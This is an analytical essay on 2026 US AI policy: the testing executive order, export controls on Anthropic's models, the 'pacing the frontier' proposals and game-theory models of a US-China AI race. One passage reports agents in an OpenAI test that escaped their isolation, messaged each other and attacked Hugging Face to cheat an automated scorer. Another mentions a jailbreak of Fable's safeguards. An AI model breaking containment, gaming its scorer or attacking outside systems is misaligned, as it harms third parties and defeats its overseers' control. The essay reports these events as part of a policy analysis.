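| Government access before other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
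| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Tests | Classified; hacking ability only | Classified; hacking ability only |
| Licensing | Disclaimer | Same disclaimer |
| Deadline for the framework | 60 days after signing | 60 days after signing |
| Commerce Department's role | Head of its standards institute consulted | Commerce Secretary consulted, through the same official |
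| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury | Led by the Treasury |
| Crimes committed with AI | Priority for prosecutors | Priority for prosecutors |

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the earlier version as stricter and credits Sacks with several concessions, including the voluntary framework and a scope limited to advanced models. The leaked draft already had both, though he may have won them earlier in the drafting. The only important change after 21 May was the shorter window.

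Sacks called that change a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying releases, according to the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. His claim is plausible if a company can run the government's tests alongside its own final checks. Ball, quoted in the same post, considered the change a very small concession given what Trump had said about the draft. Chilson welcomed the shorter window but noted that the government had no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered or for giving its advice on trusted partners.

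The cut from 90 days to 30 addresses the complaint about delay, but not the danger that a voluntary process will become mandatory. The offices, the classified tests and the disclaimer are the same in both versions, so that danger was as good a reason to reject the order on 2 June as it was on 21 May.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

By early June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against its use for hacking, and had offered a related model, Mythos 5, to a more limited group. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The government normally uses such letters for goods like advanced chips, and can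 issue them immediately without public consultation.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The method had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that before the launch it had tested the safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours in total.

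*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by Sacks. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. CyberScoop supports Anthropic on one point, reporting that older commercial models and Chinese models already had the abilities at issue. If so, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers, though it inconvenienced a very large number of ordinary users.

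The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein found it plausible, but noted that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that he set no criteria for reimposing them.

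### Licensing without published rules

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

| | Testing under the June order | Export controls on Anthropic | Limit on GPT-5.6 |
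|---|---|---|---|
| When it applied | Before release | After release | Before broad release |
| Could the company refuse? | Yes, on paper | No | Yes, on paper |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 18 days | About 12 days |
| Public criteria | None; the tests are classified | None | None |

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because companies now know what may happen if they refuse a request. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

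CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. In early November, the administration declined to produce key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore know of two cases of government control in June and July, but cannot tell how often officials have delayed a model since. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so whatever system exists does let powerful models through.

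### Did blocking the mild rule produce a harsher one?

The timing closely fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction. On 26 May they warned of improvised rules, and the government improvised one 17 days later. But the postponement probably did not cause the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Trump had signed the order before the withdrawal, and even if he had signed it on 21 May, agencies would have had until 20 July to design the framework. The government had also tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, so a lack of early access was not the problem.

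Officials may instead have imposed the controls simply because they believed the report of a dangerous jailbreak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, while others saw a new round of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose them on comparable models. But the dispute cannot explain everything, because two weeks later OpenAI, which had no such dispute, had to limit GPT-5.6.

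Sacks could also claim that events proved him right, since government review became hard to refuse within a month of the order. The limit on GPT-5.6 supports this claim because it closely resembled the order's plan for trusted partners. The export controls do not, because they came from an older law that the government could have used without the order. The White House had also begun controlling who could use Mythos before the order, which suggests that officials were moving towards intervention because of the models' growing abilities, with or without the order.

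A broader version of the prediction is more convincing. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the administration had time to ask Congress for a law defining when the government could block a model, what evidence it needed and how a company could appeal. Without such a law, officials who feared Fable had to choose between persuasion and a tool designed for exports. A law might not have prevented the withdrawal, but it could have forced the government to show its evidence. Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe releases but objected to how the government had acted.

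The withdrawal also makes it harder to accept Trump's stated reason for the postponement. On 21 May he rejected a voluntary wait of up to 90 days because it might endanger the lead over China. Twenty-two days later his administration forced one of the best American models off the market worldwide, and RANE warned that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors. The two decisions are consistent if he accepts a risk to the lead only when he sees a specific threat, but then the lead is one consideration to weigh against others, which is how supporters of the original order had asked him to treat it.

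## The autumn 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole AI industry to slow down, which he had argued in January could not work. The government had let the company put its models back on the market about ten weeks earlier.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI was so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to make them stop. He did think "a slight moderation" was possible if democracies denied autocracies advanced chips for a few years and used the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He added that stronger evidence of danger might justify much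 more drastic action.

By June, Amodei thought some of that evidence had arrived. He wrote in an essay that month that Mythos, an Anthropic model that had turned out to be very good at finding software flaws, proved that AI had become a strategically important tool. He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

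### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

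The second was the attack on Hugging Face. In July OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to cheat the automated scorer. These figures are approximate because the three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and read the enormous records with AI tools that were often unreliable.

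Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't explain how he arrived at that timeline. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

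Neither reason concerns China. Amodei had come to see AI as more dangerous, which makes slowing down more worthwhile but doesn't make authoritarian countries more willing to join in. His January objection therefore still needed an answer. Part of the answer may be that his American rivals had become more willing to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said before Amodei's essay appeared that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until there were shared safety standards across the industry.

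Amodei also takes the upside argument seriously. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he thinks an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could "greatly reduce the risk". He gave no figure, but he presumably means much more than 0.6 percentage points, the reduction that would justify a one-year delay for people now alive if the risk started at 20 percent.

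### Was the 2023 pause letter too early?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

Amodei still thinks the letter made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares looking for signs of dangerous behaviour in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong.

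This is an argument about option value, which depends on how much people would learn by waiting. Suppose the next generation of models looks worth building but has a one in ten chance of causing 100 units of lasting net harm, and a six-month wait loses 2 units of benefit. If six months of research would reveal the danger one time in ten, waiting prevents 1 unit of harm on average, less than the 2 units lost. If research would reveal the danger half the time, waiting prevents 5 units on average and is worthwhile.

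Amodei is probably right that experiments on models have become much more informative, but people could have used a pause in 2023 for other things. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that independent experts would audit, which is close to what Amodei proposed in 2026. California's first safety law for frontier models took effect nearly three years after the letter. Governments can write laws without a pause, and six months might not have got them far, but a pause would have given them that much more time to prepare.

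His reasoning also needs a stopping point. Researchers will always learn more from a better model than from the current one, so someone could use the same argument to put off a slowdown indefinitely. Waiting for better models makes sense only until one of them might do something irreversible, and nobody knows when that will be. If AI is speeding up its own development, that point could come sooner than the evidence suggests.

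### The three steps

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. They need help from governments, since some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
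3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would work with employee-like access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports themselves. Evaluators can show whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the slowing depends on the other two steps, which no company can take alone.

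The third step is the hardest, because Amodei wants China's cooperation while the United States continues to deny China advanced chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them:

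| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help improve the next one |
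| Pacing | No training or deployment above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

These rules would go further than the testing order Trump signed in June, which leaves companies free to use a new model for their own research from the first day.

Amodei also opposes broad preemption. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies that have been careless from lawsuits.

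Nolan reports that the proposed speed limit is a delay of 60 to 90 days, during which a company's researchers would keep using the previous model while its safety staff could study the new one. The aim is to interrupt the cycle in which each model shortens the time needed to build its successor.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. It uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also argues for a pause. The delay is short because the previous AI model is only slightly worse at research. The last two rows below are rough estimates, extrapolated linearly from these results.

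| Wait after each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 6 months |
| 6 months | About 1 year |

If these figures are right, the proposed speed limit alone would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. But besides postponing superintelligence, the wait gives researchers time to examine each new model before it starts shaping the next one, which is when Nick Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive.

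Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, he writes, "we would stop", but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small.

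The first reason is the argument about rivals from January, which Amodei now applies more selectively. According to Mowshowitz, he answers worries about China by saying that the United States can restrain China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The same answer might also justify a short pause, depending on the size of the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He adds that if AI became powerful enough to decide everything, even the country that built it might not be able to control it.

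### Support from inside the industry

Before Amodei asked for pacing, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Parekh reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. The support is significant because the backers' companies compete fiercely with Anthropic. But it committed them to very little, since a company can safely endorse a joint slowdown while it waits for everyone else to agree.

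Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

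They proposed measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always chooses among ten equally likely next words has a perplexity of 10, and one that has narrowed the choice to five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it gives companies a single number to compare.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards that kind of training, which OpenAI had partly halted in August over safety concerns.

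### Opposition from people who want speed

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). That week he also declared that whoever wins AI, wins. These are separate arguments, because if the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to accept any delay, whatever China does. The argument about winning fails if the danger is real and the winner cannot control what it has built.

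Trump was less dismissive by early November. He said he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

Elliot Leavy (2026) gives the most developed version of the case about China in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He argues that a country can win the race by reaching superintelligence first, or by supplying the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that others build on. He thinks Amodei's plan would damage both efforts. Inspectors can't supervise everyone who modifies an open model, and its developer can't withdraw it if something goes wrong. China already leads in open models,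 he writes, and people downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months.

Leavy is right that rules relying on withdrawing a model would be hard to apply to open models. A country whose models run in hospitals and offices around the world would also gain influence that a better but closed model might not provide. But downloads are a poor measure of use, and the November principles would cover only companies near the frontier, so American developers could still release smaller open models. Because nobody can recall an open model, there is reason to test before release whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

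David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Anthropic could benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't. Testing and audits also take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's.

This charge fits the speed limit less well. Anthropic has been using its own models to speed up its research, and a mandatory wait would reduce that advantage. Whether rivals would benefit depends on how Congress wrote the rule. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, a company catching up with Anthropic might not have to wait.

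### Opposition from people who want stronger limits

Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and argues that governments rather than companies should therefore set the pace. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

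Karpf mainly criticizes the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors have power because the law puts them there and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of their pay may soon apply for a job there. Karpf expects something closer to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

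METR's report partly supports this worry. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledged that, when making judgement calls about drafting and redactions, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stood by their conclusions and published a very unflattering account. Still, an inspector with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, and so would not have had this concern.

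By November Amodei had moved towards Karpf's position. He wanted mandatory tests, legally required evaluators, and officials or licensed testers who could block a model. The objection that a company should not design its own regulation still applies, but Congress can use Amodei's proposals without accepting his choice of limits.

Others think the proposals are far too weak. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of a canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. If self-improvement took six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, Anthropic's 14-day wait for each one would add up to 12 weeks.

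### What Anthropic did, and what it cost

Anthropic announced several measures of its own on 30 November. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it. Parekh also lists a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its safeguards against misuse, and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

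ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed but loses six weeks in a year still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as before. The delay could therefore matter a good deal in Anthropic's race with OpenAI but barely change how soon society has to deal with more powerful AI.

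Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45, just after investors learned that the company would train its next model later, hold back new releases and move some of its best researchers to other work. This is evidence against the idea that investors immediately punish any restraint.

The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that restraint costs a company little, and it doesn't show that the delay caused the rise. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, when the shares closed at about $97. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the rise of $14.57 a share on 30 November added about $260 billion. It is hard to see how a six-week delay could be worth that much to shareholders. The stock was also volatile, and had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before.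 Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them may have concluded that the company had an extraordinary model. OpenAI's proposal for common limits came out the same day, so investors may also have expected competitors to slow down.

The price reflects the losses investors expected, most of which would come later. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and customers would not notice that the next one was late until a competitor offered something better. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension after a rival had released a stronger model would be a much better test of how much delaying costs the company.

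## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Many opponents of the autumn proposals fear that China would keep developing AI while American companies waited. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that fear is a good reason to race.

### When racing is the better choice

Suppose two countries each decide whether to develop AI cautiously or to race. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one races, the cautious country gets 0. The racing country gets 6 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control, so its average payoff is 6 times its chance of keeping control.

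| A country's own choice | Payoff if the other is cautious | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, with a 5/6 chance of keeping control | 5 | 1 |
| Racing, with a 1/2 chance of keeping control | 3 | 1 |

If the chance of keeping control is 5/6, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by both being cautious. In this prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise to be cautious is worthless because each country gains by breaking it.

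If the chance is only 1/2, racing against a cautious country pays 3, which is less than caution pays. Each country now wants to be cautious if the other is, and to race if the other races. This is a trust dilemma. Let q be the chance that the other country is cautious. Caution pays 4q on average and racing pays 3q + (1 − q), so caution is better when

**4q > 1 + 2q, or q > 1/2**

The game changes from one to the other when the chance of keeping control is two in three, because the payoff for racing alone is then exactly 4. Two people can therefore have the same opinion of the Chinese government and still disagree about slowing down. Someone who thinks an accident is unlikely will race even if China is sure to be cautious, while someone who thinks an accident is as likely as not will want to know how far China can be trusted.

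### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team whose capability minus safety is highest finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

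A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for an equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that the n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, so each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

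**s = µ ÷ (e × n)**

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated with this formula and with the model's formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
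| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams doesn't raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Information about capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks.

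"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between teams to build AI. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, which measures how much each team dislikes the idea of a rival winning. A bigger lead allows more caution, which is a good reason to want one. But the model assumes that the leader uses its lead this way, and a real leader might keep racing.

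*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which can be far worse than losing the race. Both countries race if they are nearly level and don't fear a catastrophe much, and both pause if they fear it enough. Between these extremes, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. American critics of pacing have this last case in mind. That case requires the follower to fear losing control much less than the leader does.

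Fear of falling behind can also make people take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more in the short term, but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants' early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe development. Only the participant who took the risk bore it, whereas losing control of an advanced AI could harm both countries.

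### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It accepts the racers' own assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

A government that saw its rival close to a decisive advantage from AI would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres before it was too late. Losing control of AI would also be more likely, because AI could give one country such an advantage only if it improved too fast for others to keep up, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a country that avoided war and kept control of its AI might lose its democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would be more powerful than any domestic institution.

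This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence will decide everything. It is weaker against the more modest view that the United States should keep a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman describe as the dominant view in American politics.

They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance that China builds it below 10 percent.

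### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one country's defensive steps provoke another because governments can't read each other's intentions and preparations for defence often look like preparations for attack. Both countries can end up in a race that neither wanted. In the example with a 1/2 chance of keeping control, this happens once each country thinks the other is more likely to race than to be cautious.

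AI is prone to this problem because a model that finds software flaws can be used to repair them or to break in. The American government presents its limits on chip exports as protection, while the Chinese government calls them containment. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create one, since each country treats the other's spending as evidence that it is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

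The security dilemma explains a race only if both countries mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate regardless of what the other does, reassurance won't stop it, and restraint will help it win. The Cold War offers evidence of both patterns. American progress spurred on Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, but the Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own.

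### How far behind China is

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026), the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI looks at which models succeed at which tasks, and uses this to estimate both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

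DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. The choice of tests matters because strong models all get similar scores on easy ones. On three sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. But on CAISI's private software test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

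Newer evaluations found smaller gaps. The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to an American model from the previous December, and the gap was even smaller in hacking. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could.

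| Chinese model | Date in 2026 | Comparable American model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | GPT-5, overall | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | GPT-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Claude Opus 4.6, hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Mythos Preview, building cyberattacks | 4 months |

Britain's AI Security Institute also found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

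Some reports claimed more than the evidence supported. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it had beaten the best public American models in one ranking of front-end coding. A week later, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

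Other estimates vary with their methods. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of the center's report. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of about 3 percent in performance, which can't be converted into months. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

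Together, the tests suggest that American models lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and by closer to four in hacking. They cover only models that outsiders could test, and companies in both countries may have better ones. Such a short lead also limits what an American company can achieve by holding a model back. Trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but within months anyone could download a Chinese model with similar skills.

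### The lead in computing power

A long pause would erase a lead of several months. But in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's more important lead is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. Pacing means doing less research on stronger AI while people continue to use existing models. Parrack assumes that this is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without losing its lead.

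Individual American and Chinese companies are closer in computing power than the two countries are. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to happen in sequence. If both laboratories had equally capable AI, the American one might do research only 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5.

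On these figures, an American laboratory could match a Chinese one's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. With twice the Chinese laboratory's research computing, its research would go about 1.4 times as fast. The table shows how a six-month lead, measured in months of Chinese progress, would change at various speeds.

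| American research speed | Lead after one year |
|---|---|
| Stopped | None; it disappears after 6 months |
| Half of China's | None; it disappears after 12 months |
| Equal to China's | 6 months |
| 1.4 times China's | 11 months |
| 1.9 times China's | 17 months |

A pause and a slower pace therefore affect the lead very differently. By the same calculation, if American laboratories already worked 1.9 times as fast, their lead should be growing by almost eleven months a year, but the tests show it holding steady or shrinking.

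Part of the explanation may be that the advantage is recent, since Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. Chinese laboratories may also be making up the difference by copying American work. If so, an American laboratory that only matched the pace of their independent research would gradually lose its lead. But slower American progress would leave them less to copy, so the loss would be smaller than a comparison of current speeds suggests.

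Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while American companies remain divided. This is a serious possibility, because a project combining four Chinese laboratories of the size Parrack assumes would have more computing power than the leading American company.

Export controls might fail during the slowdown. Suppose America has nine units of computing power and China has one, and America then doubles its stock. If China adds half as much as America does, as the Institute for Progress expected under looser controls, the ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 3 to 1. If China adds only a tenth as much, the ratio rises slightly.

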